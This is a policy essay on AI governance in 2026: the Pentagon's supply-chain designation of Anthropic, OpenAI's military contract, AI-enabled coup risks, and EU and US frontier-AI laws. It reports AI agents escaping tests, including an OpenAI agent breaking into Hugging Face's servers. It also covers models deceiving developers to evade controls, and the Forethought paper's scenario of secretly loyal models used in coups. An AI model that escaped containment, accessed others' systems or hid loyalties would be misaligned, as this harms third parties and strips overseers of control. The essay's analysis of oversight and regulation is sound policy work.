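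Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

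### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It won one case and lost the other.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
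| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, but the government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

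The Washington case depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's "noble intentions" don't matter, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Anthropic had later resolved those problems, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

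Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant subversive or deceptive interference, not limits a company enforces openly. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority's reading is hard to limit because every leading American developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

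On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the designation stands, so the military can't use Claude, and contractors may have to find and remove it from their government work.

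On November 20 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. But according to RedState's account of the ruling, Anthropic permits weapons development. Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell whether Michael was describing Anthropic's terms loosely or referring to terms they haven't seen.

### What OpenAI agreed to

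OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on February 27, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reprints the company's three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no using its models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.

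OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operates, and not on devices in the field that could control a weapon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that this lets the company verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. In March, Sam Altman announced additional contract language. He also wrote that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, couldn't use the service without a further contract change, according to Townhall.

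Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim that the contract prevents mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of the protections. Both criticisms have merit, because a term allowing "all lawful purposes" prohibits only what the law already prohibits, and only OpenAI and the Pentagon can see whether OpenAI's monitoring works.

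Anthropic had firmer contract wording but no technical means of enforcing it, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept control of the servers. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier would interfere with a model during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. This suggests the Pentagon cared most about who would have final authority under the contract. Hegseth's January order makes it hard for any other supplier to obtain similar limits, although almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal.

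### Who should decide?

The case for leaving the decision to the government has three premises.

1. Voters can remove a government, but they can't remove a company's executives.
2. Congress and the courts set the limits on military action, and elected leaders and the officials they appoint choose among the lawful options.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes over part of that choice, and its refusal could cost lives in the middle of an operation.

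The Washington court's majority accepted a version of this, writing that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. No commander could plan around such a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, which press reports submitted by Anthropic identified as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. But nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection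 to that use.

Even if all three premises are true, they only justify buying from another supplier. The designation went much further, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic could survive that loss, and by November investors valued it at almost $2 trillion, partly because Lin's early order had blocked most of the measures. A smaller supplier facing the same threat would probably drop its limits.

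The case for letting a supplier refuse starts from a gap in the law.

1. Existing law leaves some kinds of surveillance legal partly because they used to be too laborious to apply to everyone.
2. AI removes most of that labor.
3. Legislatures take years to respond.
4. Developers know what their models can do and where they fail, and they can refuse immediately.

Suppose that an agency may lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and that an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's records into a profile. Profiling 260 million adults would take 130,000 analysts working for a year. If a model can do the same work by processing 50,000 tokens per person, at $5 per million tokens, profiling all of them would cost $65 million. Buying the records would still be lawful, even though no legislature had voted for profiling the whole adult population.

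The fourth premise is the weakest, because a refusal stops little if another supplier will do the work. If five companies could each supply a model and each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about a third of the time. Developers also know less about war than soldiers do, so their technical knowledge covers only part of the question.

Both arguments look weaker when someone else holds the power. Suppose the leading developer's owner opposes helping an ally that another country has invaded. If suppliers may veto any use, the owner can stop the military from using AI to help, even after Congress has voted for the aid. Or suppose a president wants a list of everyone who attended protests against the administration, and government lawyers think compiling it from purchased location data is lawful. A supplier that accepted an "all lawful uses" clause has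 agreed to help compile that list.

A reasonable rule would have to be tolerable in both cases. A supplier could exclude whole categories of use, in published terms offered to every administration, but would have no say over individual operations. An owner who wanted to obstruct one policy would have to give up an entire line of business before knowing who would be in office. The government could buy from another supplier but couldn't punish the one that refused. Anthropic's two limits mostly fit this rule, but exceptions granted by telephone don't.

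Even under the rule, the effect of a company's refusal depends on the number of suppliers. One refusal protects almost nobody when there are many other suppliers, but a sole supplier's refusal is a veto over national policy. Neither is a good substitute for a decision by the legislature.

### The old need for cooperation

The dispute also bears on a less familiar check on power, the need for other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized control in Moscow, but their coup failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Anyone who takes power illegally needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders and other people to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn others.

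*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the people. It identifies three ways this might happen. A head of state could fill the military and the civil service with AI systems that obey one person. Someone could build secret loyalties into a model, which would behave normally until it had a chance to act on them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. The plotters might be generals, a president or the executives of an AI company.

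If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82 percent. This calculation is rough because real people influence each other, so both refusal and obedience spread, but a plot with fewer people still has fewer chances to fail.

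This argument requires AI to follow orders well, but not to want anything. It also requires AI that can replace most soldiers and officials, including in physical work, which is a much stronger assumption than AI that can analyze intelligence. A country might notice the replacement and stop it, but this would be difficult because each step would have an ordinary justification, such as saving money or keeping soldiers out of danger.

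On this view, a model's ability to refuse an order has some value to a democracy. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and an AI system that replaces them should have some equivalent. "All lawful uses" formally permits such refusals, but the Washington majority treated a trained refusal as a form of manipulation that can justify exclusion. A supplier that wants military business now has a reason to train refusals out, perhaps including some that the law would require of a soldier.

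Companies should not hold the check instead, because a developer that can train a model to refuse can also train it to favor the developer. The government made a similar point in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, arguing that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model". The court found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, but the concern is reasonable for every supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

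### Who sets the acceptable risk?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, make a different objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Since the Cold War, engineers have judged nuclear and other safety-critical systems against thresholds for how much risk society will accept, but AI has no agreed thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have substituted their own looser terms and tests, and have used a supposed arms race to justify them. The military then adopts AI sooner, and with weaker safety assurance, than it would other equipment, and unelected people have decided how much danger to human life is acceptable.

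They think this also damages national security, because an unreliable or easily compromised system is a weakness in war. A model that identifies targets correctly 99 percent of the time will still misidentify 100 out of 10,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the targets are, how often people make the same mistake, and who checks the result, and racing to deploy the model does not settle any of these.

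Their criticism applies to both sides of the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic decided that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to decide otherwise, but neither had a public standard that Claude could pass or fail. Anthropic erred toward caution, which is better than the reverse, but a company can change a private threshold when it needs a contract.

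Supporters of faster adoption can reply that delay also kills people if a better system would have protected soldiers or spared civilians. This is a fair reason to compare AI with the human performance it would replace rather than with perfection, but it doesn't justify letting the supplier or the military choose the threshold alone.

### Rules for government use

Several proposed norms would reduce the need to trust either side. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that independent experts audit models for secret loyalties, with access to the models and their training data. Testing answers alone is too weak, because if a hidden loyalty affects the answer to only one prompt in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. Auditors would therefore also need records of who changed the model and how, and developers would need security against insiders.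 Audits should also cover versions that governments alter for their own use, since officials could add a loyalty to their own leader.

Disclosure of government uses of AI would be easier to adopt. A government could publish the kinds of decisions in which it uses AI, the limits in its contracts and the number of people whose data it analyzes, while keeping operations and technical details secret. Legislators with security clearances could see the rest. The public learned about Anthropic's two limits largely because the negotiations broke down, and it should have a more reliable way to learn what a military may do with AI. Disclosure has little effect if nobody can act on it, and agencies could describe their uses too vaguely to be useful.

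The Forethought paper also recommends sharing advanced capabilities among several independent groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. Within a government, this means legislators, courts and inspectors should have models about as good as the executive's. An oversight committee with a dozen staff can't read what an agency produces with thousands of AI agents, but it might be able to with agents of its own.

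The Anthropic dispute shows that such access needs to be independent of the executive. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, an executive agency that buys for much of the government, agreed with Anthropic to provide Claude to all three branches. When Trump issued his order in February, the agency immediately suspended every Anthropic model on its shared platform. A legislature that wants to check the executive should sign its own contracts, preferably with more than one developer. But wider access creates more places from which a model or sensitive data could leak.

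Legislative approval of major deployments would most directly address the question that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. Lawmakers would have to define "major" by what a system does, since a rule based on cost would miss a $65 million program that profiles everyone. The definition might cover AI that selects human targets without a person's approval, analyzes data on a large share of the population, or replaces a large part of an armed force. Routine uses such as translation and maintenance wouldn't need a vote. Each approval would state the permitted purpose and acceptable error rate, and would expire after a few years.

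The United States already does something like this for one surveillance power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, lapses unless Congress renews it. The deadlines have forced public arguments about the Americans whose messages agencies also collect. But Congress has renewed the power several times, so requiring a vote does not guarantee restraint.

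The main objection to requiring a legislative vote is that a military can't wait months for one while an enemy uses a new system. An emergency clause could allow use for 60 days before approval, the same period as in the War Powers Resolution of 1973. Presidents have often interpreted that resolution narrowly, so the AI version would need a firmer consequence, such as an automatic end to funding. A legislature controlled by the president's party might approve whatever the president wants, but its members would have voted in public, and voters could hold them responsible. Suppliers could still decline the work. But if Congress had voted on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons before the Pentagon asked for them, much less would have depended on two clauses in Anthropic's contract.

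## Laws that bind developers in Europe and the United States

By early December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws on the safety of frontier models, but Congress had not. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American policy research organization CSIS, finds signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement about what should happen when a framework is weak, or when a model does harm before its release.

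### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that a failure could cause damage across the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add others. The duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, even if it publishes the weights.

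Developers of such models must test them (partly by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These requirements are broad, so in 2025 independent experts drew up a more detailed code of practice for the Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

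Under that chapter, a developer studies at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept and goes ahead only if the model stays within that limit. It also names the attackers its security should stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. This security requirement is closer to RAND's third security level than to its fifth.

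The developer gives its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The public gets summaries, and only where publishing them helps people assess or reduce the risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act, but mainly by postponing rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants.

### California and New York

California's *SB 53*, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

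A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe what outside parties did.

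SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework and avoid misleading statements about it, but doesn't require the model to be safe. A developer that promises little can therefore comply easily. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law in terms of disclosure and transparency. Publication is still useful because employees, customers and prosecutors can hold the company to its promises.

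New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

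New York still gives its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write and enforce rules for frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This power, which California's regulators lack, lets the department make the duties stricter without a new vote. A new office inside the department will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

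| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission's powers since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who is covered | Anyone offering a model with systemic risk in the EU (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much as in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
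| Assess | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks, including from internal use | Catastrophic risks |
| Secure | The model and its hardware | Unreleased weights, as the developer's framework sets out | Much as in California |
| Publish | Summaries, where they help (code) | Framework, plus a report with each new model | Much as in California |
| Report incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code) | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |
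| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |

The EU gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* shows that California's reporting deadlines were already in the bill before the governor signed it.

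As written, European law gives the Commission more information than any American regulator gets, but California law makes more information public. The penalties differ even more. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum European fine is $300 million, 300 times the maximum fine in California.

The state laws are also poorly suited to the events of 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they mostly define a critical safety incident by harm that has already happened, such as death, injury or property loss. They also count a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but California excludes deception during an evaluation. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody was injured, and the break-in arose from a test. California law might therefore not have required OpenAI to report the incident, though the company disclosed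 it anyway.

### The first test of the EU's new powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents about a model, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can fine a developer just for giving misleading answers to a formal request. Companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Anthropic had no comparably clear process when the US government made it suspend Fable 5 in June.

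In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had escaped from tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission had asked both companies for details of the incidents and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings as early as December, though possibly not until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. That was still its position on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

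Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the exemption seems to apply if the company was only testing an unreleased model. There is good reason for the exemption, because developers find dangerous behavior by provoking it, and a law that punished them for what they found would encourage them to look less hard.

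The Commission has some decent answers:

- The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. That would mean very little if everything before release were exempt.
- The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers is certainly in the real world, although the Act defines such testing as something a developer sets out to do, and nobody planned these break-ins.
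- Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a developer's later training of a model as part of the same model's life. If an escaped model was a variant of one already on sale, it would be harder to call it a mere research project.

Bloomberg's sources suggested, more narrowly, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks like the Commission's best argument, because the Commission would be blaming the companies for careless containment rather than for running the test.

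Timing is another problem, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened after the duties took effect but before the Commission's power to fine began on August 2. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a weakness in containment that continued after that date.

If the companies win this argument, European law will barely constrain a model until its developer decides to sell it, and developers already have reasons to keep their strongest models for internal use. If the Commission wins, a foreign regulator will supervise experiments inside American laboratories. Bloomberg expects that to increase tension with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

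### Consumer law in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, under much older consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending them subpoenas over possible violations, in an inquiry that began in the summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

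The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A developer that advertises strong safeguards and doesn't maintain them could be liable for deception under existing law. SB 53 may make such cases easier, since it requires large developers to put their safety practices in writing.

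Consumer law is an awkward tool for this, though. An escaped agent usually harms strangers rather than customers, so a legal theory based on misleading customers may not apply. The FTC also generally can't impose a civil penalty for a company's first violation of the general ban, and has to obtain an order that it can enforce later. If an agency punishes only broken promises, a company is safest if it promises less. Anthropic had already softened its commitments in February. Axios reported that the company said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

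### Attempts to override the states

Federal officials have spent more than a year trying to remove state AI laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts all three attempts.

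In July, the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but pressure may still lead a state to weaken its own. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

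Only Congress can settle the matter cleanly, and its proposals have moved toward preserving state laws. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would have blocked state rules for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could override the state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because of that override. In September, Senate negotiators were still offering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models in return for overriding state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, the leading bills all left stronger state laws in place.

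### What the bills in Congress would add

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. No American law now does this, apart from the export powers that Commerce stretched to cover Fable 5.

| Proposal | Who would test | What it adds to existing law |
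|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Independent organizations | Outside checks on developers and a federal minimum, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | A license: no release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy; discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability, tests before internal use, limits on the pace of development |
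| Amodei's outline | Independent testers, with evaluators inside the companies | Risk assessment before training, safety thresholds, a wait before a model helps build its successor |

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the July version, which used California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and set its higher tiers by spending on AI development. Spending is a better test than revenue, which can miss a company that sells little but trains enormous models. But the July bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision allows stronger state laws, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had introduced the bill with her, hadn't signed on to the revision.

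Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, the Act would be useful for making the process formal. The customers and companies affected by this summer's restrictions had no published standard to meet and no ordinary route of appeal. A statute could provide both, but if its criteria were vague, it would make the lack of a clear standard permanent.

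The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before employees use them and again before release, which would address the gap that the summer's escapes exposed. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could recover its losses more easily. CAISI could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

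*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, its only Republican backer, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Leaving that power with the states may therefore be one of the few ways to win Republican votes for a federal regulator.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The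 Hugging Face breach would probably have met neither condition, because it began in a test of an unreleased model.

None of these proposals was close to passing in early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

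### Amodei's waiting period

Under Dario Amodei's November outline, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. No existing law contains this idea. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the waiting period alongside mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, outside testing, evaluators with "employee-like access" and a government power to block unsafe models.

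The wait would matter more as AI research speeds up. If building a successor takes *d* days and cannot start until a wait of *w* days is over, a developer can build 365/(*d* + *w*) generations a year. When *d* is 180, a 90-day wait lowers this from about 2 to about 1.4. If AI cuts *d* to 30, the same wait lowers it from about 12 to 3. Even if building a successor took no time, the wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year. The rule would therefore hardly affect a slow developer but would stop a very fast one from building several more generations before anybody had examined its latest model.

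The actual slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models could continue research during the wait. The effect also depends on what counts as "much stronger". If the threshold were a 50 percent improvement on some test, a developer could make five improvements of 10 percent each and end up 61 percent ahead without ever waiting. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, provided they had a measure of capability that developers couldn't easily game.

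Anthropic has also sent Congress a more cautious draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would require outside reviews and incident reports, but the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The thresholds and waiting period in Amodei's outline, published later that month, would put much more pressure on a company that had not yet caused a disaster.

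### Capture, delay and competitiveness

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit, usually to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable when the company proposing the rules leads the market. Compliance costing $20 million a year would take 4 percent of a developer's revenue if it earns $500 million, but 0.04 percent if it earns $50 billion.

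The thresholds in the state laws partly address this concern by exempting start-ups below $500 million from most duties. Embedded evaluators and liability for escaped models would also fall hardest on the companies that Sacks suspects of seeking favors. His suspicion fits Anthropic's draft bill better than Amodei's outline. The draft would override some state laws and stop every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model. Requiring a judge's approval is ordinary fairness, and Anthropic understandably wants it after June. The public benefit of overriding state laws is less clear.

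Capture could also come later, through whoever does the testing, because a private assessor that depends on five customers will be reluctant to fail one of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent. That favors the SAFE AI Act's arrangement, though government evaluators would also be more useful than private ones to a president who wanted to punish a company.

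Both developers and supporters of regulation worry about delay. Developers fear that a review will hold up useful products, including tools that defenders need. A fixed deadline and testing that starts before the model is finished would limit this, and the two-week restriction on GPT-5.6 did little visible harm. Supporters of regulation fear that the law will come too late. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) contrasts the incremental pace of legislation with the speed of the technology. The SAFE AI Act would add to the delay, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, but Anthropic thinks its systems might automate the work of top research teams in early 2027. The bill's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, which helps, but an official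 who used it without working evaluations would be guessing, much as Commerce was in June.

Some critics want much stricter laws. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

The competitiveness argument is weakest against existing laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws, 131 of which passed in 2025. The frontier laws in California and New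 York are now very similar, and publishing a framework costs little compared with training a model. European and state rules also apply to foreign companies that sell there, although a foreign developer that publishes its weights and earns little may fall below the states' revenue threshold or ignore a fine.

Limits on the pace of development would slow American laboratories but not Chinese ones. If the American lead is six months and the limits delay each new generation by 90 days, the lead is gone after two generations. Amodei's waiting period therefore needs either tighter chip controls to keep the lead from shrinking or an agreement under which China waits too.

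## What enforcement requires and who would be responsible

A waiting period, a security level or a ban on some use of a model changes what developers do only if somebody can enforce it. In the seven cases, the enforcer was often the developer.

| Case | Who set the condition | Who checked it | Who could stop the release | What breaking it cost | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic, joined by the US government for the top tier in October | Anthropic | Users lost access; Anthropic risked its reputation | Rejected applicants could reapply after seven days |
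| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | British and American testers, before the weights were out | Moonshot, and presumably China's government, until July 27; nobody since | Nothing | Nobody |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Commerce for Fable 5; the White House and OpenAI for GPT-5.6 | CAISI, after the order; White House staff | The same officials | Threatened civil and criminal penalties for Anthropic; unknown for OpenAI | Anthropic could seek a license; customers had no procedure |
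| Security of weights | Each developer | Mostly the developer | The developer | Up to $1 million in California for ignoring a published framework | The developer, in court |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders, under a board committee | Reputation | Nobody |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Anthropic, by contract | The Pentagon, which was also the user | The Pentagon; Anthropic could only refuse new terms | A contract dispute at most, while keeping the limits cost Anthropic the designation | Anthropic, in two courts |
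| EU and state laws | Legislatures | The European Commission; state officials, mainly from companies' reports | Only the Commission | Up to 3 percent of turnover in the EU; up to $1 million or $3 million in the states | The developer, in court |

In four of the seven cases, a developer set its own condition and could have changed it the next day. The last column also shows that developers can sometimes go to court, while a hospital that lost Fable 5 or a company left off the GPT-5.6 list had nowhere to complain.

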